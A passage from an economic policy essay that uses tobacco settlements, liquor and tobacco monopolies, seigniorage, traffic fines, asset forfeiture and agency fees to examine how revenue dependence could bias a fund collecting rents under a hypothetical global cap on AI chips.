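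The payments probably caused the extra spending. A state could not increase its share by running a bigger program, and states with more smokers did not spend more once Singhal took the size of the payments into account. The timing also fits, since spending rose only when the money arrived, not during the lawsuits, when the public was learning about the industry's conduct.

Singhal argues that politicians rewarded health groups for helping to win the money, so that such groups would keep bringing in funds. States that had never sued, where these groups had presumably done less, spent less on tobacco control. Republican governors also spent less than Democratic governors.

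This makes it hard to believe that cigarette money simply turns a state against tobacco control. But the study covers only the first few years of payments, and a state can be generous with a windfall before its budget comes to depend on it.

The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending* shows that states' total spending on prevention reached $750 million in fiscal year 2002, fell to $538 million by 2005, recovered to $717 million in 2008 and fell again to $457 million in 2012. Both declines came when states were short of money, which suggests that they saw prevention as easy to cut. But states also need cigarette revenue most when they are short of money, so the timing does not rule out Haile's explanation.

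In fiscal year 2026, the states budgeted $729 million for tobacco prevention, slightly less than in 2002, even though prices have risen by well over half since then. That is 3.4 percent of the $21.7 billion they expected to collect from tobacco taxes and settlements, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total FY2026 State Tobacco Prevention Spending vs. State Tobacco Revenue*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends $3.3 billion, or about 15 percent of that revenue. In January, the American Lung Association (2026) gave 40 states an F for their prevention funding. Kentucky devotes half of its $94.4 million in settlement money to agriculture and none specifically to preventing smoking, according to LexingtonKY.news' *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags*.

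Jayawardhana, Bradford and colleagues (2014), in *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts*, measured each state's tobacco control with an index combining its resources, its ability to run programs and its actual efforts, using values from four years between 1999 and 2006. Higher settlement payments were associated with weaker tobacco control, with the index 0.316 points lower for each extra dollar per person.

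This effect is implausibly large. Payments typically differed from the average by about $13 per person, which would imply a change of more than four points on an index where a typical difference is less than one. The direction could still be right, but payments grew while many states were going through a budget crisis, which might have weakened tobacco control regardless of the payments. The study is suggestive, but Singhal's evidence is stronger because it shows a sudden change when the money arrived.

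### States that sold their payments

The little evidence available mostly does not support the idea that states fought smoking harder after selling their payments, which they should have done if Haile is right about securitization. Keller, Beyer and colleagues (2009), in *Tobacco Cessation Quitline Spending in 2005 and 2006*, studied telephone services that help people quit. After allowing for political ideology and overall spending on tobacco control, they found that states that had sold some or all of their payments spent less per person on these services in both years.

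This does not show that selling the payments caused the lower spending, because states in financial trouble might be more likely both to sell their payments and to cut services. Without the adjustments, the difference was not statistically significant. Jayawardhana and colleagues got similar results when they left out the states that had sold payments, so securitization probably does not explain the link they found between higher payments and weaker tobacco control.

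Washington's experience supports Haile's position. *Effective Tobacco Control in Washington State* reports that the state's funding for tobacco control rose from 19 cents per person in 2000 to $4.81 in 2005, although the state sold part of its settlement payments during that period. Adult smoking fell from 22.5 percent in 2001 to 17.6 percent in 2005, a larger drop than the national one. But most of the increase in funding began before the sale, and Washington had kept 71 percent of its payments.

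None of these studies settles whether securitization changed tobacco policy, and it could plausibly have worked in either direction. A state that has sold its settlement payments loses less revenue when people quit smoking, but it also has less money left to help them quit.

### Higher taxes and less smoking

The strongest evidence against Haile's worry is that states kept raising cigarette taxes and people kept giving up smoking. Between 1998 and 2008, all but five states raised their tax, and twenty raised it by a dollar or more per pack. New York's went from 56 cents to $2.75. The settlement also made cigarettes more expensive, and Viscusi and Hersch estimate that this reduced sales by 7 to 13 percent.

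But a state that cared only about money would have raised cigarette taxes too. The price elasticity of demand for cigarettes is about 0.4 to 0.7, so sales fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises. Suppose a pack costs $5, including a $1 state tax, and the elasticity is 0.4. If every state adds another dollar of tax, the price rises by 20 percent and sales fall by 8 percent. For every 100 packs sold before, tax revenue rises from $100 to $184, while settlement income falls from about $40 to $37.

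The tax increases therefore show that settlement income did not stop states from reducing smoking, but they do not show that states put health before money. Smoking bans are better evidence of that, because they reduce sales without raising revenue. ProPublica reports that bans and large tax increases together made smoking fall much faster than the bond forecasts. Some of the governments that adopted bans hurt their own finances, or at least those of their lenders.

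Politics probably made this easier. About a fifth of American adults smoked in 2005, so the nonsmoking majority could raise money by taxing smokers, and many nonsmokers also wanted smoke-free restaurants and offices. Haile cites research finding that a tax on a product is more popular when fewer people buy it. In 2026, The Center Square reported that campaigners and state officials were again proposing higher cigarette taxes.

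### From cigarettes to chips

The states taxed cigarettes, restricted where people could smoke and paid for prevention, but nobody capped how many cigarettes companies could sell. The case therefore cannot show whether revenue would influence the level of a cap. To increase cigarette sales, a state would have had to repeal popular laws, whereas a cap-setter could allow more chips by changing one number. But people would be more likely to notice a higher cap than a neglected prevention program.

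The levy base matters at least as much. The settlement charges a fixed amount per cigarette, like a fee per chip, so it brings in more when companies sell more. If the states had instead capped cigarette sales and auctioned the permits, they would have had the opposite incentive, because demand for cigarettes is not very sensitive to price. With an elasticity below 1, each cut in the number of permits would have raised more money. The elasticity of demand for chips is much less certain.

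Sharing the money would weaken the incentive less with chips than it did with cigarettes. Each state controlled only its own tobacco policy, and most of the settlement income lost through that policy was lost by other states. Under a global compute cap, the members would make one decision that changed all their incomes. In the earlier example, that was the difference between losing $314,000 and losing $15.7 million.

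The *Price* case is particularly worrying for a chip fund because Nvidia dominates AI chip design even more than Philip Morris dominated cigarettes. If inspectors caught Nvidia hiding chips, the rules might call for a halt to its production or a fine large enough to threaten the company. Governments expecting a payment from Nvidia that month would then have a reason to ask for leniency, even if the payment was only 1 percent of their revenue. They might also favor rules that kept new chipmakers out. Inspectors might agree because fewer companies are easier to watch, so it would be hard to tell whether the rules were motivated by safety or money.

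Borrowing against chip income would also be riskier than borrowing against tobacco payments. Smoking is a steady habit, and professional forecasters with decades of data still underestimated its decline by almost half. Chip income depends on new technology and on a cap that could fall to zero in an emergency. Investors would demand high interest or, as in New York, a promise that the government would cover any losses. If the government made that promise, a halt in chip production would require it to pay investors just when it lost its chip income, which is one argument for banning such borrowing.

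Singhal's result is the most encouraging for a chip fund. Groups that helped win the tobacco money got some of it spent on their cause, and groups that campaigned for a charge on chips might secure money for inspections or safety research. But they would face stronger opposition than the tobacco groups did if the rest went to a dividend. Most Americans did not smoke, so they lost nothing when a state made cigarettes more expensive, whereas under Plan A every adult would receive a check that depended on how many chips and robots the government allowed.

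## State monopolies in alcohol, tobacco and money

The American states collected money on cigarettes that private companies made and sold. A government that supplies the product itself has a bigger stake because it can keep the profit as well as the tax. It can also change the quantity directly. Governments have supplied alcohol and tobacco themselves, and nearly all of them supply money.

### Gothenburg's liquor company

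In the 1860s, the Swedish port of Gothenburg gave its license to sell spirits to a single company meant to reduce drunkenness. A private barkeeper earns more when customers drink more, so the city wanted to take private profit out of the trade. *Temperance Question* (Thulin, 1914) traces the first such company to the town of Falun in 1850, but Gothenburg developed the idea and gave the system its name. Shareholders could earn at most 5 percent a year on their capital, and the rest of the profit went to public uses.

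The city at first spent the surplus on services for workers that it had no legal duty to provide, but it soon began putting the money into its general fund. According to an old newspaper article held by the National Library of New Zealand, the town received seven tenths of the surplus, and the rest went to the Crown and the local agricultural society. Blomquist and von Koch (1904), in *The Temperance Movement*, called the change a mistake, though a smaller one than people supposed. They argued that nobody can draw a clear line between what a town must pay for and what it chooses to pay for, so liquor money relieves the town's budget either way. A rule that chip rents may pay only for good causes would have the same weakness.

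The British temperance reformers Joseph Rowntree and Arthur Sherwell thought that public reliance on liquor profits was a serious danger. Their *British 'Gothenburg' Experiments and Public-House Trusts* (1903) reported that these profits equaled about a third of Gothenburg's municipal revenue, which gave local taxpayers a direct interest in encouraging sales. American states get a far smaller share of their revenue from the tobacco settlement. "Public cupidity must not take the place of private cupidity," Rowntree and Sherwell warned. The system's founders had not wanted the money to go to the city budget, but no law specified where it should go.

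Yet Blomquist and von Koch report that the consumption of spirits per person in Gothenburg fell by about 45 percent in twenty years, compared with 40 percent in Stockholm. Across all Swedish towns, the number of licenses for shops and bars fell from 216 per 100,000 inhabitants in 1870 to 80 in 1900.

The money may still have had an influence. A monopoly seeking only profit might also close bars and raise prices, just as a chip fund that collects all the rent may want fewer chips than a free market would supply. Swedish public income from liquor licenses and company profits rose from 2.3 million kronor a year in the early 1870s to 10.8 million in the late 1890s, partly because more towns adopted the system. A better test is whether towns resisted further limits that would have cost them money.

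Thulin reports that some Swedish towns applied the system's principles less strictly because they shared in the profits, and that towns in various places opposed or disliked measures that would have cut drinking appreciably. Abuses were most common in small communities. This is the most direct evidence from Sweden that dependence on liquor money led towns to allow more drinking, but Thulin does not say how many towns behaved this way or how much more people drank as a result.

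Gothenburg later became stricter. From October 1912, its company sold bottled spirits only to people with personal permits, refused permits to anyone convicted of drunkenness, and limited how much each person could buy. In 1914, Stockholm introduced a similar system, designed by the physician Ivan Bratt, which gave each customer a passbook and a quarterly ration. By then, towns had to share the income with county councils, agricultural societies and every rural district in the country, so a town that cut its sales bore only part of the loss. Across Sweden, dependence on liquor income probably weakened the limits on liquor in some towns without stopping the general decline in drinking.

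### Norway's attempts to remove the town's interest

When Norway's parliament authorized similar companies in 1871, it tried to avoid Gothenburg's problem by requiring them to spend their surplus on "objects of public utility," such as charities and parks, instead of handing it to the town. People called this variant the Bergen system, after the port whose company began work in January 1877. According to a newspaper account in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, the Bergen company greatly cut the number of places selling spirits and closed its bars from Saturday afternoon until Monday morning. Berner, in *Social Conditions*, part of an official account of Norway from 1900, boasts that the country did not "tempt the municipalities to improve the state of their finances" by selling spirits.

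The temptation had returned. Hauge (1996), in *Alkohol i norsk historie*, explains that many towns used the surplus for ordinary municipal purposes and focused more on raising income than on limiting sales. Rowntree and Sherwell add that charities and town improvements had come to depend on the liquor trade. In 1894, parliament cut the towns' share of the surplus to 15 percent, gave 65 percent to the national government and left 20 percent for temperance societies and other groups. Papers Past's *The Liquor Laws of Norway* reports that a Scottish commission praised Norway in 1907 for avoiding the serious defects of the Swedish law, though Norway had needed two attempts to do so.

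The law of 1894 also let all men and women over 25 vote on whether their town should sell spirits. When it took effect, 51 of Norway's 58 towns had a liquor company. Only 27 towns still allowed sales in 1899, and 13 in 1916. Before 1894, a town that closed its company could lose the whole surplus. Afterwards it lost only 15 percent, which may have made closing easier. But parliament introduced the votes and cut the towns' share at the same time, so we cannot tell from these numbers how much the money mattered. According to Statistics Norway, the 26 towns that closed their companies between 1895 and 1899 had about 5,700 inhabitants on average, while the 25 that kept them had about 18,600. Opposition to drink may simply have been stronger in small towns.

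Berner reports that Norwegians' yearly consumption of spirits fell from 2.8 liters of pure alcohol per person in the early 1870s to 1.2 liters in 1896–98. Prestoungrange's *The Position in Norway*, a hostile account from about 1907, objects that spirits sales were unusually low by then because drinkers had switched to *laddevin*, a cheap fortified wine. Consumption of laddevin rose by about 1.6 liters per person between the late 1880s and the late 1890s. At 20 percent alcohol, that is 0.3 liters of pure alcohol, or about a fifth of the fall in spirits. Switching to other drinks therefore explains part of the fall, but not most of it unless people also drank much more beer.

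The hostile account is more convincing about how little the companies controlled. In Christiania, now Oslo, the company sold about 413,000 liters of spirits a year, while private merchants licensed by the company sold an estimated 2 million. Norway had largely taken the liquor money away from the towns, but company officials still thought they were getting too little of the merchants' profits, so they raised the top license fee from 10,000 kroner to 17,000. Income from the fees rose by about a tenth in 1905.

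Parliament removed the local interest completely in 1918 by giving the companies' entire surplus to the national treasury, according to *Historisk oversikt alkohol i Norge 1816-2021*, a timeline from the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. Prohibition soon superseded that law. The government founded a national monopoly, Vinmonopolet, in 1922, and the local companies closed in 1938.

### A Scottish village and an English rector

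Rowntree and Sherwell also studied small British experiments, including a pub in Kelty, a Scottish mining village. The pub made £602 in profit in 1900. The society that ran it gave £50 to the library and hired a district nurse, who was very popular. Opponents, among them the village doctor, feared that villagers who benefited from the profits would want the drinking to continue. Rowntree and Sherwell could not tell whether the pub had increased drinking, partly because Kelty had five other pubs.

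People in Kelty generally agreed that most objections would disappear if public managers took over every pub and the village received only a fixed grant for alternatives to drinking. The village would then gain nothing from an extra pint, but it would still have a reason to keep the pubs open if the grant depended on them. Similarly, a chip fund with a fixed income might still resist a complete halt to production.

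The rector of Hampton Lucy in England, who ran the village inn on similar principles, told a royal commission in 1898 that he had never felt tempted to raise its profits for the good of the parish. He said he could imagine the temptation, but not in anyone who really cared about sobriety. That may well have been true of him, since he had started the scheme himself to reduce drinking, but a later manager might have cared more about the parish charities.

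### Sweden's modern monopoly

Sweden extended Bratt's rationing to the whole country. According to The Local's *The most drunken country in Europe* (2018), it lasted from 1917 to 1955, and rations depended on a person's age, sex and family situation. When the government ended rationing, it merged the local companies into Systembolaget, which still runs the only shops in Sweden allowed to sell drinks stronger than 3.5 percent alcohol.

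Systembolaget reports to the health ministry and has no mandate to make a profit. In 2024 its operating profit was 331 million kronor, less than 1 percent of its 39.4 billion in sales. The government could collect the same alcohol taxes from private shops, which would probably sell more, so keeping the monopoly may cost the treasury money.

Medical Xpress (2010) reported an estimate by experts from five countries that replacing Systembolaget, Sweden's state alcohol retailer, with private liquor stores would raise consumption by 17 percent. Centre for Addictions Research of BC's *The Public Health Benefits of Alcohol Regulation* (2017) gave a larger estimate, equivalent to 108 more beers per person a year if private liquor stores took over and 169 more in a second privatization scenario. These figures are model forecasts, since Sweden has kept its monopoly.

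The end of liquor rationing in Sweden tested a different policy, a limit on quantity. Consumption rose sharply and drunkenness offenses doubled even though the state still sold the liquor, according to *Righteousness or the right to drink?*, a comparison of Sweden and Finland. Some of the increase may have come from medium-strength beer, which Sweden deregulated at about the same time. Finland relaxed a milder form of rationing in the same decade and saw no such change. The paper suggests that Sweden's stricter rules had created more pressure for a liberal reform. It does not trace the decision to end rationing to a need for revenue. A strict compute cap could create similar pressure among people who want more AI, whoever collects the chip rents.

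### China's tobacco monopoly

In China, the State Tobacco Monopoly Administration regulates cigarettes and the China National Tobacco Corporation makes them. Caixin Global's *China Appoints Taxation Veteran to Head State Tobacco Monopoly* (2026) describes the two as one institution with two names. The institution belongs to the industry ministry, and Tobacco Tactics' *China National Tobacco Corporation* notes that it is also responsible for tobacco control. The company had 96 percent of the Chinese market in 2022, according to The Examination's *China Tobacco by the Numbers*.

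China's tobacco monopoly generated a record 1.65 trillion yuan (about $244 billion) in profits and taxes in 2025, Main reports in *China has the world's largest smoking population. Is it harming the economy?* That was about 7 percent of national government revenue and nearly as much as China says it spends on defense. The money has become more important because a long property slump has reduced local governments' income from land sales, according to World Trade Scanner's *China Smoking Habit Fuels Government Revenue*.

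Cigarette sales rose 39 percent in China between 2003 and 2023 and fell 26 percent in the rest of the world, according to Dong (2026). A pack costs about $3 in China, roughly a third of the American price. A smaller share of Chinese people smoke than 13 years ago, but total sales have kept growing.

Global Tobacco Index's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025), which comes from critics of the industry, reports that the monopoly protects those sales by using its authority to obstruct smoke-free laws. The monopoly is also responsible for the health warnings on packs, which are weak and still consist only of text, as anyone can check. Local governments have become less committed to restrictions since the pandemic because they need the tax revenue. The index recommends that Beijing count dependence on tobacco taxes against local governments when evaluating their performance.

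The need for revenue does not fully explain China's tobacco policy, because the government could probably collect more by raising taxes and selling fewer cigarettes. In May 2015 it raised a cigarette tax from 5 percent to 11 percent. Wholesale sales in the first month were 15.9 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Caixin Global's *China Urged to Raise Tobacco Taxes as Health Costs Outpace Industry Revenue* (2026). Customs Today (2016) reports that the industry still paid 20.2 percent more into public finances that year. Neither figure measures the tax's effect exactly, since shops may have stocked up beforehand and the state tobacco company may have handed over more of its profits. Still, both are consistent with the low price elasticity of demand for cigarettes.

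A treasury that cared only about revenue would therefore have wanted to raise the tax again, but China had not done so by mid-2026. One likely reason is that the producer, which wants to sell cigarettes, is represented inside the government. Officials may also want to protect jobs in tobacco regions or keep cigarettes cheap for poorer smokers. Yao Laiying, formerly deputy head of the national tax administration, was appointed head of the monopoly in March 2026. A tax official might defend the industry's income, but might also see that a higher tax would raise more revenue.

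China's tobacco monopoly has probably increased smoking by weakening the rules against it. It is harder to tell how much of this is due to fiscal dependence, because rising incomes also made cigarettes more affordable, and the monopoly would have had reasons to protect its sales even if it had paid the treasury much less. An agency that both enforced a compute cap and ran chip factories would have the same conflict of interest.

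### The inflation rate that raises the most money

Seigniorage is the income a government gets from issuing currency. A banknote costs very little to print, and the government can spend it at face value. If the government issues too much money, prices rise and the notes people already hold lose value. As with chips, the public authority controls the supply, and the amount that raises the most revenue can differ greatly from the amount that serves the public.

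In lecture notes on the subject, Obstfeld (2023) divides the income into two parts:

seigniorage = π × m + change in m

Here π is the inflation rate and m is the purchasing power of the money people held at the start of the period. The first part is the inflation tax. If prices rise by 5 percent, people need about 5 percent more cash to buy the same things, and they have to work or give up goods to get it. The second part is income from people who want to hold more purchasing power in cash, usually because the economy has grown.

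The economist Phillip Cagan worked out in 1956 how inflation changes the amount of money people want to hold. In Cagan's model, when money grows at a steady rate g per month and the economy does not grow, prices also rise at the rate g, and

revenue = g × a × e^(−b × g)

where a is the purchasing power people would hold without inflation and b measures how strongly they avoid money as inflation rises. Faster printing brings in more revenue at first, but people respond by holding less cash, which shrinks what the government can tax. Revenue peaks when g = 1/b.

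If people would hold cash worth 2.5 months of national income at zero inflation, and b is 5, revenue peaks at inflation of 20 percent a month, when the government collects about 18 percent of national income. Many central banks aim for inflation of about 2 percent a year, which would bring in only 0.4 percent. In *Inflationary Finance and the Welfare Cost of Inflation*, Barro estimated that revenue peaks at about 15 percent of national income, with inflation of about 140 percent a month, which would more than double prices every month.

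Friedman (1971), in *Government Revenue from Inflation*, added economic growth to the calculation. A growing economy needs more money each year, so the government can issue some without causing inflation. High inflation reduces the revenue from this too, because people hold less cash. In Cagan's model, the inflation rate that raises the most revenue is therefore lower than in an economy without growth, by an amount equal to the growth rate.

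Governments have sometimes pushed inflation past even the rate that maximizes revenue. According to Sargent, average inflation exceeded that rate in all seven hyperinflations that Cagan studied. One explanation, which the John Locke Foundation quotes from Friedman, is that governments rarely look beyond the next election, and printing money faster is sure to bring in more before then, while most of the damage comes later.

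Benati (2023), in *The Monetary Dynamics of Hyperinflation Reconsidered*, instead argues that the peak does not exist. In data from 20 hyperinflations, from the French Revolution to Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, revenue was higher when money grew faster, at every rate of inflation. Cagan's formula produces a peak whatever the data. Benati gets a better fit with a formula that holds the elasticity of money demand with respect to inflation constant at about 0.5. The table compares the two formulas, set to give the same revenue at 20 percent a month.

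| Money growth per month | Revenue with Cagan's formula | Revenue with an elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 4.5 percent of national income | 5.8 percent |
| 20 percent | 18.4 percent | 18.4 percent |
| 40 percent | 13.5 percent | 26.0 percent |
| 80 percent | 3.7 percent | 36.8 percent |

The formulas roughly agree at low rates but differ enormously at high ones, and estimates of the revenue-maximizing compute cap could be wrong in the same way. However, inelastic demand encourages a government to print too much money, because supplying more raises inflation, while it encourages a cap-setter to allow too few chips, because supplying fewer raises their price.

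Governments' need for revenue clearly changed the quantity of money in hyperinflations. German inflation was already very high when France occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, in January 1923. The occupation greatly widened the government's deficit, and Benati plausibly attributes the subsequent explosion in prices to this shock. The evidence for ordinary times is much weaker. If governments treated inflation as one tax among many, they should raise it when they raise other taxes. Around 1990, Poterba and Rotemberg called it an unresolved question whether governments behave this way. Governments may also cause inflation for other reasons, such as to create jobs before an election.

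### Central banks and the treasury's share

Many countries try to keep these motives out of monetary policy by letting an independent central bank set it. In a 1993 paper, the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 percent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 percent in Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent. Countries with more independent banks did not have noticeably slower growth or higher unemployment.

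Central bank independence may not be the cause of low inflation. Germans' memory of the hyperinflation of 1923 could explain both why they wanted an independent bank and why they would have punished any government that let prices rise. The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that banks and other financial firms dislike inflation and, where they are powerful, secure both an independent central bank and low inflation. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron compared a wider range of countries and found that independence explained little once they accounted for other differences, and that openness to trade and the government's need for revenue mattered more. If they are right, a legal guarantee of independence may not hold when a government badly needs money.

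The treasury still receives most of the profit. A central bank uses the money it creates to buy government bonds and other assets, pays its own expenses from the interest, and gives the treasury what remains. The people who decide how much money to create therefore do not get a larger budget by creating more. The treasury would like a larger payment, but it does not decide how much money is created.

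The US Federal Reserve's recent decision to raise interest rates cost the Treasury a great deal of money. The Fed paid the Treasury more than $100 billion in 2021, roughly 2 percent of federal revenue. In 2022 it began raising rates quickly to bring down inflation, which also increased the interest it owed commercial banks on their deposits. Its profits turned into losses, including more than $100 billion in 2023, and its regular payments to the Treasury largely stopped. Under its accounting rules, it keeps later profits until they have covered the losses.

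An independent office for compute caps could copy this arrangement, but outsiders would find it harder to judge its decisions. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, so anyone can see when a central bank misses a target of 2 percent. Nobody can measure how far a compute cap is from the safe level, so an office that set the cap too high to please the treasury might not be found out until something went badly wrong.

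## Agencies that keep fines and fees

Some police officers and regulators make decisions that can raise money for their agency or for the city that employs them. Central bankers, by contrast, don't get a larger budget by creating more money. Police and regulators make thousands of these decisions a year, under rules that differ from place to place, so researchers can measure the influence of money much more precisely than they can for a liquor monopoly or a tobacco settlement.

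### Traffic tickets

A Massachusetts police officer who stops a speeding driver can issue a fine or a warning, which has no consequences. *Political Economy at Any Speed* (Makowsky and Stratmann, 2007) examines speeding stops in April and May 2001 in every Massachusetts town and city except Boston. Officers fined 46 percent of the drivers they stopped, and the town kept half of each fine.

State law limits how much these towns can raise from property taxes, their largest source of income, but a town can ask its voters to approve an exception. In towns where voters had refused, local officers were 28 percentage points more likely to fine a driver of the same speed, age, sex and race, and the fines were up to 10 percent larger. Most of the extra fines went to drivers from out of town, who cannot vote there and usually have to travel further to contest a ticket in court.

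Towns that refuse higher taxes might differ from others in ways that affect driving. State troopers provide a check because they stop drivers in the same towns but work for the state. They reacted much less to a failed tax vote than local officers did, although the difference was only marginally significant.

The local officers did not receive the fines themselves. An elected board that sets the town's taxes also appoints the police chief for a term of at most three years, and the chief evaluates the officers. People can therefore face pressure to raise money even when they gain little of it directly. The staff of a chip fund might face similar pressure even if nearly all the chip rents went to someone else.

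*Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror* (Garrett and Wagner, 2009) used annual data from 96 North Carolina counties between 1990 and 2003. Police issued significantly more tickets in the year after a county's revenue fell. A 10 percent steeper fall was associated with a 6.4 percent higher growth rate of tickets, a small effect that would turn growth of 5 percent a year into about 5.3 percent. But ticketing did not decline when revenue recovered. Similarly, officials who loosened a compute cap when revenue fell might not tighten it again when revenue recovered.

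An effect in North Carolina is surprising because the state's constitution gives traffic fines to the public schools. *We are NOT Ferguson* (Denning 2015) points out that neither the city that employs the officer nor the judge profits directly. The county may still benefit. The newsletter North Carolina Rabbit Hole reports that Charlotte's school district receives its fine money as part of the county's overall contribution, so a county that expected more from fines could contribute less of its own money.

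Indiana provides a cleaner test of whether it matters who keeps the money. Its cities learn how much property tax they can collect only after they finish their budgets, and some have lost as much as 48 percent of what they planned. A city with its own court keeps a large part of its ticket revenue, while the county and state share the money from other cities' tickets. *Police issue more traffic tickets when cities need revenue* (Mughan and Singla, 2023) found that a shortfall led to more tickets only in cities that kept the revenue. The extra tickets went to white and higher-income drivers, who were more likely to pay.

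Judges also responded to the city's need for revenue. An Indiana judge can suspend a driver's license to encourage payment of an overdue ticket, and judges did so three days sooner for each 1 percent increase in that need. A court is supposed to be a check on the police, but it is a poor one if it raises money for the same city budget.

### Tickets that prevented crashes

Extra tickets can make roads safer even if a town issues them for the money. This is hard to measure by comparing towns, because dangerous roads have both more crashes and more tickets. In *More Tickets, Fewer Accidents*, Makowsky and Stratmann (2008) therefore looked at tickets that towns issued because they were short of money, since a town's finances have no obvious connection with how dangerously people drive. They used monthly data from 338 Massachusetts towns between April 2001 and January 2003, and again treated votes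 on higher property taxes as a sign of financial trouble.

Every 100 extra tickets prevented an estimated total of about 14 crashes and 6 injuries. The effect on deaths was uncertain. A simpler comparison of the same towns over time suggested that 100 tickets prevented only 5.5 crashes. This estimate is probably lower because police also write more tickets when driving gets worse.

The larger estimate may be too high. The average town had 37 crashes and 82 tickets a month, so the estimate implies that doubling the number of tickets would have prevented nearly a third of crashes. The result also relies heavily on the minority of towns that held tax votes, only 18 of which had a vote fail. On the other hand, a town that is short of money might neglect its roads, which would make tickets look less effective than they are. It is believable that more tickets reduce crashes, but not by as much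 as the larger estimate suggests.

Towns' need for money improved safety here because they had been issuing too few tickets to prevent many crashes. Chip revenue could also improve safety if the existing cap was too loose. In the original hypothetical market, a fund that collected all the rent would want to lower the cap from 12 million chips to 8 million. That would be enough if safety required a cap of 8 million, but if it required 4 million, the fund would oppose the remaining cut.

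### Ferguson

A town that profits from tickets also has no financial reason to stop at the number that best protects the public. Ferguson, a suburb of St. Louis, issued far more. The Department of Justice's *Investigation of the Ferguson Police Department* (2015), which followed a police officer's killing of Michael Brown, a Black teenager, in 2014, found that the city budgeted for large increases in fines and fees every year and pressed the police to deliver them. In March 2010, the finance director warned the police chief that revenue would be hard to raise "unless ticket writing ramps up significantly." Three years later, the director asked the chief for a 10 percent increase, and the chief said the police could try. Officers' promotions depended heavily on how many citations they issued.

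Ferguson's court used its powers mainly to collect money. In 2013 it issued more than 9,000 arrest warrants, mostly in cases that began with minor violations such as parking offenses. One woman who parked illegally in 2007 received a $151 fine plus fees. By the end of 2014 she had spent six days in jail and paid $550, and she still owed $541 because the court had added charges for missed payments and court dates.

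The investigators concluded that racial bias was also partly responsible. Black people made up 67 percent of Ferguson's population but received 90 percent of the citations. In Indiana, by contrast, financial pressure led to more tickets for white drivers. The emails show that Ferguson officials wanted revenue, but evidence from one city is not enough to determine how much less harshly its police would have behaved without that pressure.

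Ferguson was an extreme case of a common arrangement. North Carolina Rabbit Hole cites a New York Times map of more than 700 American municipalities that get over 10 percent of their budgets from traffic fines and fees. One Oklahoma town of 870 people collects more than $1 million a year, or about $1,150 per resident. Mughan (2020) found that small cities and those that collect little property tax are more likely to use their courts to fund general government. These cities also have the fewest ways to replace the court revenue.

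### Police who keep what they seize

American police can seize cash, cars and other property that they connect to drug crimes, often without a conviction. In the 1980s, Congress and many states let police keep much of what they seized, to encourage them to pursue drug dealers. In *Finders Keepers* (2004), Baicker and Jacobson studied how this affected police work and the budgets that counties gave their police. In the five states with the most complete data, seizures were worth almost 7 percent of those budgets.

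Counties took much of the money back. Using data from 48 states in the 1990s, Baicker and Jacobson estimated that for each extra dollar police seized through a federal program, the county cut the police budget by $1.55 the next year. When they allowed for separate trends in each state, the estimate fell to 95 cents and was not quite statistically significant. The exact figures are doubtful, since a county has no obvious reason to take back more than the police gained. Counties with budget deficits made deeper cuts.

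Expected budget cuts explain little of why police were seizing more. Baicker and Jacobson tested this explanation using the fact that cities tend to spend more on police in years with mayoral elections. They found that an extra dollar of police funding reduced seizures by only about 6 cents.

Police responded to how much money they actually got to keep. Where state law gave them another 10 percentage points of seized property, they seized about 19 cents more per resident (the average was $1.14), and a further 9 cents in states where counties took little back. Drug arrests rose only in those states, by about 17 per 100,000 residents (the average was 446). These estimates are less reliable than the ones for county budgets because state laws did not change during the study, so Baicker and Jacobson had to compare different states. Their figures for state seizures came from only five states.

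The money also affected which drug crimes the police pursued. Where they could keep more of it, a larger share of their drug arrests were for possession and a smaller share for selling. Baicker and Jacobson describe New York commanders in the 1980s who put roadblocks on the southbound side of a highway, where buyers were bringing cash into the city, instead of the northbound side, where sellers were taking drugs out. Yet the policy may have done some of what Congress wanted. The published version of the study, *Finders keepers* (Baicker and Jacobson 2007), also found higher heroin prices, which suggests that the extra policing made drugs harder to supply.

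When state law did not let police keep seized property, they often found another way to keep it. North Carolina's constitution gives seized property to the schools, but police who work with a federal agency can get back about 80 percent of what they seize. According to North Carolina Rabbit Hole, the state's police seized nothing under the state program in two decades and nearly $300 million through the federal one. *To Serve and Collect* (Makowsky and colleagues, 2019) adds that seized money often stays with the police even where state law sends it elsewhere, because nobody monitors it well.

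### The patent office

The US Patent and Trademark Office decides whether an invention deserves a patent, which gives its owner a temporary monopoly. Since 1991, fees have paid for almost all of the office's work. The fees for examining an application cover less than a third of the cost. The office makes up the difference mainly from fees for issuing and renewing patents, which it can collect only if it grants the patent.

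Suppose an examination costs the patent office $4,000 and the applicant pays $1,200 in advance. If the office rejects the application, it loses $2,800. If it grants the patent, it can expect another $4,500 in issue and renewal fees, for a net gain of $1,700.

*Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2013) compared more than two decades of decisions before and after the change in 1991. It found that the patent office became more generous mainly toward the patents that earned it the most, as expected if fees influenced its decisions. These were patents in fields where owners usually renew, and patents for large companies, since small ones pay half price. The discount that Congress gave small inventors may therefore have hurt them by making their patents less profitable to grant.

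Other explanations for lax decisions do not fit this pattern as well. Examiners spend only about 18 hours on an average application and have to show why it should fail. These facts favor applicants in general, but they don't explain why the office became especially generous toward the most profitable patents after 1991. However, technologies with high renewal rates may have changed in other ways during the 1990s.

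The bias was strongest when the office showed signs of being short of money, so the office looks more like an agency struggling to pay for its work than like Niskanen's bureau, which always wants a larger budget. A shortage of time had a similar effect. Techdirt's *Shocked, Shocked To Learn The Patent Office Is Structurally Designed To Approve* describes Frakes and Wasserman's later study of millions of applications from 1983 to 2010, which found that the office granted more patents when it had a large backlog.

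Frakes and Wasserman have also discussed raising the patent examination fee and using some of the money to help small inventors. The patent office would then depend less on granting patents for revenue, because applicants pay the examination fee whatever the outcome.

### The drug regulator

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, has charged this kind of fee since 1992. A company now pays more than $4 million to apply for approval of a new drug, and it does not get the money back if the agency rejects the application. Companies also pay a yearly fee for each approved drug, but this gives the agency little financial reason to approve more drugs. The law determines how much the fees should raise in total, and the agency sets each fee to reach that amount, so another approval mostly spreads the same total across more products.

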